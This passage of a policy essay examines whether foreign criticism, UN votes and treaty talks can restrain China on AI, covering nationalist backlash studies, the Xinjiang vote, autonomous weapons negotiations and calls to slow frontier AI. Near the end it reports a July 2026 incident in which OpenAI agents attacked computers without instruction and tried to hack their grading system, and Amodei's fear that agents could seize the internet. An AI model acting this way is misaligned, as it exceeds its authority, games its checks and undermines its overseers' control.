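The backlash was stronger among people who took more pride in their country and among those who distrusted American policy towards China. General dislike of the United States does not seem to explain it, because people who viewed America favourably reacted more strongly. Gruffydd-Jones concludes that respondents stopped thinking about women's rights and started defending their country against a rival.

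At the end of the survey, people who had read the criticism learned that the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government and not the Chinese people. When they answered the question about women's rights again, the backlash had disappeared. This suggests that critics should distinguish a government from its citizens. But this test is weaker than the main experiment, because the same people answered the question twice and may have guessed what the researcher was looking for.

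The survey also measured opinions only minutes after people read the statement, and the respondents were richer, better educated and more urban than China's population as a whole. A real event offers some evidence that the effect is not limited to surveys. In July 2011 President Obama met the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader, while a national survey happened to be under way in China. In *Meeting the Dalai Lama and perceptions of democracy in China* (2018), Gruffydd-Jones compares people interviewed just before and just after the meeting. Among people with above-average patriotism, the share who considered China democratic was more than 11 percentage points higher in the five days after the meeting than before it. The study does not show how long the difference lasted.

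Chinese citizens sometimes accept foreign criticism, even from the United States. For *Hostile Forces* (2022), Gruffydd-Jones and his assistants also interviewed more than 200 people, most of them on the streets of a city in eastern China. Many interviewees rejected American criticism over women's rights and were even more hostile to American criticism of ivory use in traditional medicine. But most accepted criticism of China's air pollution, whether it came from the United States or the UN. They could see the smog for themselves, and many already considered it one of the country's worst problems.

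The ivory interviews are a warning for AI campaigners. Few people had thought much about ivory before, so when they heard an American complaint, they mainly noticed that it was American. Most people in China have probably thought even less about the dangers of superintelligence. But the government announced a ban on the ivory trade soon after the interviews, so a hostile public reaction to foreign criticism does not always stop officials from doing what the critics want.

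More recent research also suggests that the United States strongly shapes how Chinese people see other issues. In *The enemy behind the scenes*, Wang and Hsu surveyed people in China twice after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. They found evidence that propaganda portraying the United States as the hidden adversary behind the war helped win support for Russia. They did not randomly assign people to see the propaganda, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment's.

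PoliSciData's *U.S. Rights Abuses Strengthen Support for Minority Rights in China* summarises another study by Gruffydd-Jones, in which reports of racial discrimination in the United States increased Chinese support for minority rights. Chinese state media may publish such stories to embarrass Washington, but readers can apply the same standard to China. Chinese coverage of reckless American AI companies might similarly make people in China more willing to restrain Chinese ones.

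### Why the Party publicises some criticism

The Communist Party deliberately publicises some foreign criticism instead of censoring all of it. Gruffydd-Jones collected 1,337 instances of foreign pressure over human rights in China between 1979 and 2011 and found that the *People's Daily* had reported 228 of them, or 17 percent. The newspaper was up to 118 percent more likely to report criticism from the United States than from other Western countries, and it hardly ever reported criticism from outside the West. It was also more likely to report general complaints than new details about particular abuses, and it published only 0.4 percent of the detailed accusations.

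What the paper printed also depended on relations with Washington. In the four weeks after a clash with the United States, such as the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, it reported about five times as much American criticism as at other times. After Chinese leaders visited the United States, it reported much less.

Gruffydd-Jones argues that the Party publicises criticism it can present as an attack on the nation and hides criticism that would make people think about the abuses themselves. After deadly riots in 2009 in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, Turkish ministers accused China of genocide. Chinese state media left out the accusation and attacked French and American news coverage instead. Turkey was not an obvious rival, and its ministers were defending the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, many of whom speak a language related to Turkish.

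Another possible explanation is that state media report criticism people have already heard because ignoring it would look foolish. This is partly true, since criticism that appeared in *The New York Times* was almost twice as likely to appear in the *People's Daily*. But state media also publicized criticism that had received little coverage in the West, as in 2016, when they denounced a human rights prize for Ilham Tohti, an imprisoned Uyghur academic. Gruffydd-Jones has no records of officials discussing why they did this, so he infers their motives from the pattern of coverage.

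The Party chooses which foreign criticism to publicize and which to censor, and this makes it harder to persuade the Chinese public from abroad. A vague American warning about Chinese AI would suit state media. Detailed evidence from a friendly country would be more likely to change minds, but censors would also be more likely to block it.

Foreign criticism may still influence leaders even when it annoys the public. In September 1993 China released Wei Jingsheng, its best-known dissident, six months before his sentence ended. Gruffydd-Jones notes in a study of political prisoners that the release came nine days before the vote on who would host the 2000 Olympics, and that many observers thought China had given in to foreign pressure. Beijing lost the vote to Sydney, and police detained Wei again the following spring. The hope of hosting the Olympics seems to have mattered more than the criticism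 alone, as Xi's state visit did in the 2015 hacking negotiations.

### The 2022 vote on Xinjiang

The condemnation of China's policies in Xinjiang was a larger test. From 2017 the authorities there detained probably a million or more Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim groups in a network of camps. In August 2018 Chinese officials told a UN committee that there were no re-education centres. By October they were defending the camps as vocational training centres that prevented terrorism. Satellite images, leaked documents and former detainees' accounts had made denial difficult, but the government responded to the exposure by justifying the camps, and only later claimed to have emptied them.

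On 31 August 2022 the UN human rights office reported that China had committed serious violations in Xinjiang that might amount to crimes against humanity. The United States, Britain and several other countries then asked the 47-member Human Rights Council only to debate the report, not to investigate or condemn China. On 6 October the Council rejected the request by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions.

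Governments that might have had the most sympathy with the victims mostly sided with China or stayed neutral. Of the 17 Council members that belonged to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, 12 voted against holding the debate, four abstained and only Somalia voted for it. Eight of the 13 African members voted against it. Ukraine abstained but said afterwards that it wanted to support the debate. Its support would have reduced the margin to one vote.

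China had prepared for years to counter criticism over Xinjiang. In 2019, when 22 countries signed a letter criticising its conduct there, 37 others signed one praising it. In 2022 Chinese diplomats asked governments to help prevent publication of a UN report on Xinjiang, and then lobbied against a debate on it. They argued that Western countries were using human rights as a weapon and that any developing country could be the next target. This argument would appeal to governments that feared scrutiny of their own prisons, regardless of their views on the camps in Xinjiang.

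Many governments also had economic reasons to avoid criticising China. Terman told UChicago News that China's partners, including many Muslim countries, had stayed silent to protect a profitable relationship. Nearly all the countries that voted with China had joined its Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of loans and construction projects, but so had Somalia and Poland, which voted for the debate.

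It is therefore hard to say what China gave in return for votes. No public evidence shows that it traded particular loans for particular votes, and it may not have needed to, since a government that hopes for future investment has a reason to help without an explicit bargain. China did owe favours afterwards to governments that might want its protection in the same Council.

China's wider defence of its conduct more clearly harmed its interests. In March 2021 the European Union, the United States, Britain and Canada imposed sanctions on officials in Xinjiang. China retaliated against European politicians and researchers, and in response the European Parliament froze its approval of an investment agreement that had taken seven years to negotiate. Since June 2022 American law has presumed that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour and has barred them unless the importer can prove otherwise.

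These penalties and the condemnation may have had some effect. In December 2019 Chinese officials announced that everyone in the training centres had "graduated", and journalists later found that some camps had closed. But the UN report described an increase in formal prison sentences over the same period. This resembles Hafner-Burton's pattern, in which governments reduce the abuse that attracts attention but continue another. China may also have planned from the start to move from mass detention to prisons and surveillance.

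In his study of the nuclear test ban, Johnston thought that criticism from developing countries particularly influenced Beijing. The Xinjiang vote doesn't contradict him, because most of those countries declined to criticise China. But it suggests that China can now use its wealth to prevent such criticism. A resolution condemning a Chinese AI project would probably face the same lobbying, especially if many of the voting countries relied on Chinese loans or technology. The United States could protect itself in a similar way, since many of its allies depend on it for defence.

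### Public opinion on AI

If foreign criticism often fails or backfires, pressure from Chinese citizens matters more, but there is little sign of it on AI. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of US respondents.

Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, warns against taking this as free consent. Chinese censors have removed articles arguing that AI would lower the quality of creative work, and articles on whether China was cutting itself off from AI in the rest of the world. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway and later a planned national internet identity system. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account.

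The lack of independent organisations may matter even more than the censorship. In the United States, unions, parents' groups, environmental campaigners and digital rights organisations can turn private worries into lawsuits and political campaigns. Since Xi Jinping came to power in 2012, the Chinese government has closed or intimidated most of the groups that might do the same and imprisoned human rights lawyers. Wang adds that AI surveillance makes the problem worse, because people who want to protest against it must find each other and communicate where the state can watch them.

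Chinese company leaders do not exert independent pressure either. American executives often publicly predict how AI will transform civilisation, while Chinese executives say much less. They remember that Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, largely disappeared from public view after he criticised financial regulators in 2020. A Chinese AI executive who thought the race had become too dangerous would take a considerable personal risk by saying so.

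Wang makes a strong case that the survey can't measure what Chinese people would think after an open debate, but it is harder to show that they would be much more worried. People in India, Indonesia and other developing countries also tend to be more optimistic about AI than Americans are, and many of them live with far less censorship than people in China. Rapid economic growth may have taught people in China to associate new technology with a better life. The survey question was also very broad, and someone can think AI does more good than harm and still want the government to prohibit superintelligence.

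The Chinese state responds to some complaints. People can discuss scams and job losses online, particularly if they present these as problems for the government to solve. Wang mentions a recent Chinese court ruling that a company acted illegally when it dismissed an employee because AI had taken over his job. Officials can also act quickly against chatbots that they think make users emotionally dependent. But the state decides which complaints are legitimate and what to do about them.

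Public anger has changed Chinese policy on more serious matters. According to *Hostile Forces*, outrage at wrongful executions helped bring about reforms that reduced death sentences by 75 percent between 2002 and 2013. In one famous case, the state executed Nie Shubin for a murder, and another man confessed to it ten years later. But the public does not always favour restraint. In 2011 a social media campaign against a murderer's lenient sentence led a court to retry him and sentence him to death.

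Air pollution is the most encouraging example of foreign and domestic pressure working together. From 2008 the American embassy in Beijing published hourly measurements of the city's air on Twitter, and Chinese internet users compared them with the more favorable official figures. In 2012 a Chinese official demanded that foreign embassies stop publishing this data, but that year Beijing also began to publish its own readings of the most harmful particles. A national plan to reduce pollution followed in 2013. The embassy gave people measurements they could check against what they saw outside, which was probably more useful than further criticism of China.

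Public pressure can also build without established organisations. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against severe COVID-19 lockdowns, and the government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks. It is unclear how much the protests contributed to that decision, because the virus was already spreading out of control and the lockdowns were damaging the economy. Still, the protests showed that censorship does not prevent people from recognising a policy that harms them every day.

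Most citizens would not experience the dangers of frontier AI directly, as they do pollution or a lockdown. They would learn of them only from experts or the media, and the Party controls what both can say in public. Opposing frontier AI would also challenge a national goal. In 2017 the government announced that it wanted China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and officials have since treated AI as central to economic growth and military strength. The government can use complaints about fraudulent chatbots to help manage that programme, but a demand to stop training more powerful models would threaten it.

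Wang expects American negotiators to bring the disagreements of an open society to any talks on AI, while Chinese negotiators present a single position. But public worry has not stopped American companies from building ever more capable models, so Chinese leaders can point out to their own citizens that the country with the loudest critics of AI is still developing it quickly.

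## Autonomous weapons and the declarations on military AI

The longest-running campaign for a norm against a use of AI is about weapons that choose their own targets. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a UN definition of autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A person may still launch such a weapon and limit where it goes. The definition covers some old weapons too. Since 1980, American warships have carried the Phalanx, a gun that can fire at incoming missiles automatically because sailors would react too slowly. Human Rights Watch (2024) accepts that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, but notes that their targets, areas and periods of operation have been limited. It is mainly concerned about newer weapons that could target people without meaningful human control.

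Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. They want a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. This demand is more modest than a limit on frontier AI, because it would leave armies free to use AI for most other purposes and companies free to train models of any size.

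### Talks by consensus

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called for new law. The campaign now called Stop Killer Robots notes that Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. In November 2023, Human Rights Watch reported, the Geneva group agreed only to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".

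The group finished a text in early September 2026, after the United States and Russia weakened it. According to a *Washington Post* report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), they forced the removal of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same report, adds that they also removed requirements for weapons to work "predictably" and "reliably". The amendments took about 15 hours in a closed session. The US and Russian delegations each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

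China's state news agency also relayed the story. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) points out that the Pentagon's own 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contains provisions much like the deleted ones. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of that directive within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September. The American diplomats may have wanted to avoid making an international commitment to provisions that their government was about to drop. The article does not say what China's delegation did in the talks.

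The decisive conference opened on 16 November. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres asked it for a binding treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and most participants backed them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, and states would only "elaborate" an instrument.

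Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but other accounts report the same result. The experts will meet for two more years and then recommend whether their text should be binding. The Swiss chairman called this a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief was more guarded, telling reporters that the glass was half full or half empty, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

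The consensus rule explains why there is no treaty, but not why Russia and the United States were willing to be seen blocking one. Russia argued that existing law already governs the weapons, and the United States said it preferred voluntary norms. The UN, the Red Cross, the Pope and most other governments criticized both countries, but nobody threatened them with sanctions or the loss of anything they wanted. The conference was therefore a fairly clean test of disapproval alone, which did not stop either country from blocking a treaty.

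Diplomats and campaigners have voiced most of the disapproval of autonomous weapons. An Ipsos survey of 28 countries around the end of 2020 found that 61 percent of respondents opposed using them, but no public movement like the Dutch one against the neutron bomb has followed. An American president loses very little support at home by obstructing a meeting in Geneva.

### The votes in New York

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so its votes show more clearly what governments are willing to say. The Assembly has adopted three nonbinding resolutions on autonomous weapons.

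| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstained | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Abstained | For | Against |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained | For | Against |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Abstained | Against | Against |

About nine in ten of the states that voted were in favour each time. In the latest vote of the Assembly's disarmament committee, 163 states were in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

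Governments agreed on less than these majorities suggest, because Austria and the other sponsors wrote texts that many doubtful governments could accept. The 2024 resolution arranged informal consultations in New York but did not open treaty negotiations, which the United States had vigorously opposed. The 2025 resolution did not even require more consultations, as Stop Killer Robots complained in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The General Assembly instead asked the Geneva group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations".

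Russia's position has hardly changed. In the 2023 debate, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, its delegate opposed both a binding treaty and a moratorium, and argued that the weapons could make fewer errors than a human operator. The American delegate supported that year's resolution but wanted the discussion to stay in Geneva. Two years later, under Trump, the United States voted against a milder text. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it. The ease with which a change of president reversed the American vote suggests that Washington had not internalised a norm.

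Support for a treaty is lower but still broad. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign counts 130 states in favour and about a dozen firmly against. At the November conference, where fewer states took part, the campaign counted 98 as supporting a treaty or open to negotiating one. By numbers alone, 130 states would be well past Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point, but they also require the supporters to include the states without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. For autonomous weapons, those are the countries with the best drones and software, and most of them are not among the supporters.

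### China's ban on almost nothing

China has stood apart from both camps. In December 2016 it said at the Geneva talks that it favoured a binding protocol like the one on blinding lasers, a position the other permanent members of the Security Council had not taken. In April 2018 it said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners welcomed this and briefly counted China as a supporter, until its diplomats made clear that the ban would not cover development or production.

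The definition China submitted that month limits the ban still further. To qualify, a weapon must have five characteristics:

- It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- It works without human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

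If a weapon must have every characteristic in the definition to be banned, adding a working off switch or programming it to attack only tanks would exempt it. An army would have little use for a weapon that met the whole definition, since it might attack the army's own troops, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. In 2022 China proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described in much the same terms, and to regulate "acceptable" ones that remain under human control.

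Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, described this as strategic ambiguity. China can please the developing countries that want a ban by saying it supports one, while its engineers keep developing such weapons. The position may also reflect some real concern about losing control, because the Communist Party insists on commanding the army and would dislike weapons that act on their own. China would give up almost nothing by keeping the promise.

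China has also avoided the worst publicity. Accounts of the November conference blame Russia and the United States, and The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* adds Israel. Johnston's study of the nuclear test ban suggested that China dislikes being the last great power to resist a popular rule, but it has never been in that position on autonomous weapons. Its diplomats could abstain and let others block, so nobody knows how they would respond if the United States changed sides.

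### What armies are building

Manufacturers advertise these weapons as autonomous, but the battlefield evidence is much less definite. In the 1990s China bought Israel's Harpy, a small aircraft that circles over an area and dives on enemy radars without an operator choosing each one. China later displayed a similar weapon. The Harpy is autonomous by the UN's definition but not by China's, because it attacks only radars and does not learn. In 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese companies were advertising drones capable of lethal strikes with full autonomy. China has since shown swarms in which one soldier supervises many drones. None of this proves that Chinese forces have let a machine decide to kill someone, and Chinese officers say publicly that people will stay in control.

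American policy never banned autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a review by senior officials before most such weapons go into development or use. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, with China's larger forces in mind, but it reportedly delivered only hundreds on time. The United States also uses AI to find targets for people to attack. InternetUA repeats the *Washington Post*'s report that American forces used a chatbot made by Anthropic to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. The chatbot was not an autonomous weapon if a person checked each target properly, but the difference would be small if officers approved long lists in a few seconds each. American diplomats removed a rule requiring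 human review in September.

The war in Ukraine has given both sides a strong reason to automate their drones, because jamming cuts the radio link between drone and pilot. Many Ukrainian drones now lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and fly the last stretch by themselves. One Ukrainian company said in 2023 that its drones had attacked on a small scale without human oversight. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence examined a Russian drone, the V2U, and reported that it could search for and select targets using an American-made computer module. Both sources have an interest in how people see these weapons, since the company wants customers and Ukrainian intelligence wants tighter controls on exports to Russia. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few places but not widely deployed.

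Examining the wreck of a V2U can establish what its computer was able to do, but it is much harder to tell whether a person chose the target on that flight. The same drone may work in either mode, and its makers can change the software overnight. A UN panel faced this problem in Libya. It reported in 2021 that forces there had used Turkish drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that a drone had killed anyone that way. Critics trying to shame a government for using autonomous weapons will seldom have evidence as clear as the spores at Sverdlovsk.

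### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

Some governments hoped that voluntary declarations would move faster than treaty talks. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI, which cover all military uses, not only weapons.

| Summit | What the declaration asked | Endorsed by | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Responsible use in general terms, with people remaining accountable | About 60 states | Yes | Yes |
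| Seoul, September 2024 | Risk assessments, appropriate human involvement, and human control over the use of nuclear weapons | 61 states | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

Israel attended the first summit but did not endorse its declaration. The organisers did not invite Russia to either of the first two summits. The United States also presented its own declaration on military AI at The Hague, with more detailed commitments on testing and senior review. More than 50 states eventually endorsed it, but China did not.

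China signed the vague call at The Hague but declined the longer document at Seoul, and the more specific text may have put it off. The United States signed both and then refused at A Coruña, where the commitments were hardly stricter and still had no legal force. Its refusal is better explained by a new administration that disliked international rules on AI. Delegates in Spain also told reporters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitate. The Dutch defence minister called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, because governments did not want to limit themselves while Russia and China moved quickly.

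Only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the declaration, a poor result for a text that committed them to so little. Such declarations might still help officials in the countries that signed, who can cite them when a general wants to skip a test. But a norm that the United States abandoned after a change of government, and that China never really accepted, would not restrain either country in a crisis.

### Biden, Trump and Xi on human control

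The two countries have come closer to agreement in private meetings. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The wording is the White House's, and China's official summary of the meeting made the same point. Each government can therefore quote the other's words if it suspects a change of policy.

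The two presidents gave up almost nothing by making the promise. Neither wanted to let a computer start a nuclear war, and American policy had required human involvement since at least 2022. The statement also left open how far AI may shape the decision, for example by telling a president that missiles are on their way. In December 2025 the General Assembly addressed that wider problem in a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and China was not among the nine. The American vote was consistent with the Lima statement because that statement covered only the final decision.

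Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the fourth day of the Geneva conference. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding on military AI, along with other talks on the technology. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him saying humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general.

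Bessent described the understanding in more than one way. In one version, humans must be involved in "any" military decision, so a drone may not pick its own target. But he also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who orders an attack by a thousand autonomous drones satisfies this second version, because a human launched the operation. It is compatible with every weapon now in development and with the American position in Geneva that same week.

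The Reuters story quotes no Chinese official, and Bessent was speaking in a television interview. In Lima, by contrast, both governments put the same point in their own records, which matters when nobody can enforce a promise. If the Shenzhen understanding rests only on Bessent's description, Chinese officials can say they never agreed to those words, and foreign critics will have no Chinese statement to hold them to.

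### Why lasers and landmines were easier

Campaigners have reason to think a better result is possible, because they have won twice before. The first win was in the same forum, under the same consensus rule. In October 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. No army had yet used such lasers widely. The United States had a rifle-mounted system close to production and cancelled it that autumn. A Chinese state company had been advertising a portable laser for injuring soldiers' eyes, and China joined the protocol in 1998. Russia and the United States joined later.

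The protocol had no inspectors, but armies gave up little by complying. They had other ways to disable a soldier, and American officers could see that a cheap blinding weapon in enemy hands would threaten their own troops. The ban was also easy to define. Only lasers built to blind were forbidden, while those that guide bombs or measure distances stayed legal, even if they might occasionally damage someone's eyes. The ICRC had spent years explaining what sudden, incurable blindness would do to a young soldier, so most people already understood why the weapon was cruel.

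In the mid-1990s the ICRC estimated that landmines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month, many of them farmers and children in countries where the war was over. Survivors who had lost legs spoke at conferences, and Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through an Angolan minefield in front of cameras. Military experts who reviewed 26 conflicts for the ICRC found that mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome. When the consensus talks produced only weak limits in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere. Their 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines altogether, and more than 160 states eventually joined it.

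China, Russia and the United States never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, so their conduct is a useful test of whether stigma can restrain states outside a treaty. It partly restrained the United States, which has hardly used the mines since the 1991 Gulf War. But mines were also of little use in the wars it fought after that, and in November 2024 Biden approved sending them to Ukraine, where they were useful. Russia has laid them there in enormous numbers.

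Autonomous weapons lack most of what helped these campaigns. They have few confirmed victims, and the family of someone killed by a drone usually cannot know whether a pilot or a program chose the target. Armies want the weapons badly, because autonomy defeats jamming and lets one soldier use many drones. Autonomous weapons are also harder to define than mines, because a drone may need a person to choose the area, the type of target, the particular target or none of these. Campaigners respond by calling for "meaningful human control", a phrase that many governments now repeat but that the United States and China can each interpret to suit their own programmes.

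After the November conference, Løvold wrote that states serious about the issue would have to pursue it elsewhere, as Canada did with landmines. A treaty among willing states could define what is prohibited and gradually build a stigma. It would start without the main producers, and the recent history of the mine ban suggests it could run into further trouble later.

In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, and all five had left by February 2026. Each borders Russia or its ally Belarus. Ukraine, which is still at war, announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for that. The five had followed the treaty for years, and Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines. They decided to leave after Russia, which had never joined the treaty, used mines to hold off Ukraine's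 army.

The departures have not destroyed the norm. In December 2025 the General Assembly supported the mine ban by 159 votes to 1 (Russia), with 19 abstentions. The governments that left gave the six months' notice that the treaty requires, when they could have cheated. Still, these were democracies with free newspapers and active campaigners, the kind of state in which Root eventually expected international law to survive. They had followed the norm sincerely, but they abandoned it once they thought it might make them lose a war.

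Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine had also abstained in the 2024 vote on autonomous weapons. They had few objections to human control as a principle, but did not want to give up a weapon that Russia would keep. By December 2025, only Poland of the five was still abstaining, on a text with weaker demands.

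## The calls to slow frontier AI, 2023–2026, and Beijing's answers

The campaign against autonomous weapons would let companies train models of any size, but other campaigners want companies to slow down or stop. In September 2026 the head of a leading American AI company endorsed part of their case, and Chinese officials and state media responded within two days. This is the closest so far to a direct test of how Beijing reacts to public calls for restraint in AI. But he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips out of China, so Beijing may have been reacting partly to that.

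### Three years of open letters

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

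No leading company announced a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but it kept building on GPT-4. Musk announced his AI company, xAI, in July, and Google released its Gemini models in December. Chinese companies carried on too. Baidu had introduced a chatbot six days before the letter, and Alibaba introduced one in April. Neither company had matched GPT-4, so both could probably have kept to the proposed limit for months without changing their plans.

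The letter may have had more influence on governments, which began to discuss extreme risks from AI much more openly that year. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, China, the United States and 26 other countries signed a declaration saying that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but none of them promised to limit those models.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a broader demand, the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University professor who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu. Both had already discussed the dangers of AI with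 Western scientists. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

These signatures matter because foreign criticism of He Jiankui's gene editing seemed to have more influence in China once Chinese experts agreed with it. But Yao and Zhang work at a university and cannot stop a training run at a Chinese company. The heads of the largest American laboratories did not sign the statement when it appeared.

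In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed their own letter. Unlike the biologists who condemned He Jiankui, they were raising concerns about the industry that paid them. That makes their letter somewhat more credible, although it did not bind their employers.

Most American adults also think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll of October 2026. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep safety rules even if they slowed development. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for that policy, but its result is consistent with the other two polls.

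None of these answers shows whether Americans would accept a slowdown that let China take the lead. They also don't show how many people would change their vote over the issue, which is what would worry a president. The American government can certainly interrupt a company's business. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June 2026 and then restricted access to OpenAI's. But it was ordering companies it controls, and it limited sales, not training.

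### Amodei asks for a slowdown

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was an unlikely supporter of a slowdown. Earlier in 2026, his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* had described the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI as "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop without a way to enforce an agreement.

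On 12 September, Amodei (2026) partly reversed this view in a new essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. He fears that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is a July incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the system grading their work.

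The damage was small, but Amodei thinks more capable agents that behaved as badly could cause a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Amodei sees his own company's unreleased models, but outsiders have little means of checking his forecast.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

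- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

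Amodei does not want to halt training. He thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of that time. But he argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

In the essay, Amodei also proposed measures to slow China in particular. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*) and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wanted a crackdown on distillation, the training of a model on the output of a better one. He expected these measures, if done well, to slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

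| Call | What would stop or slow | For how long | Treatment of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Same rule for all laboratories |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Same rule for everyone |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | The rate at which models improve | Long enough for safety work to keep up | Coordination if possible, with chip controls |

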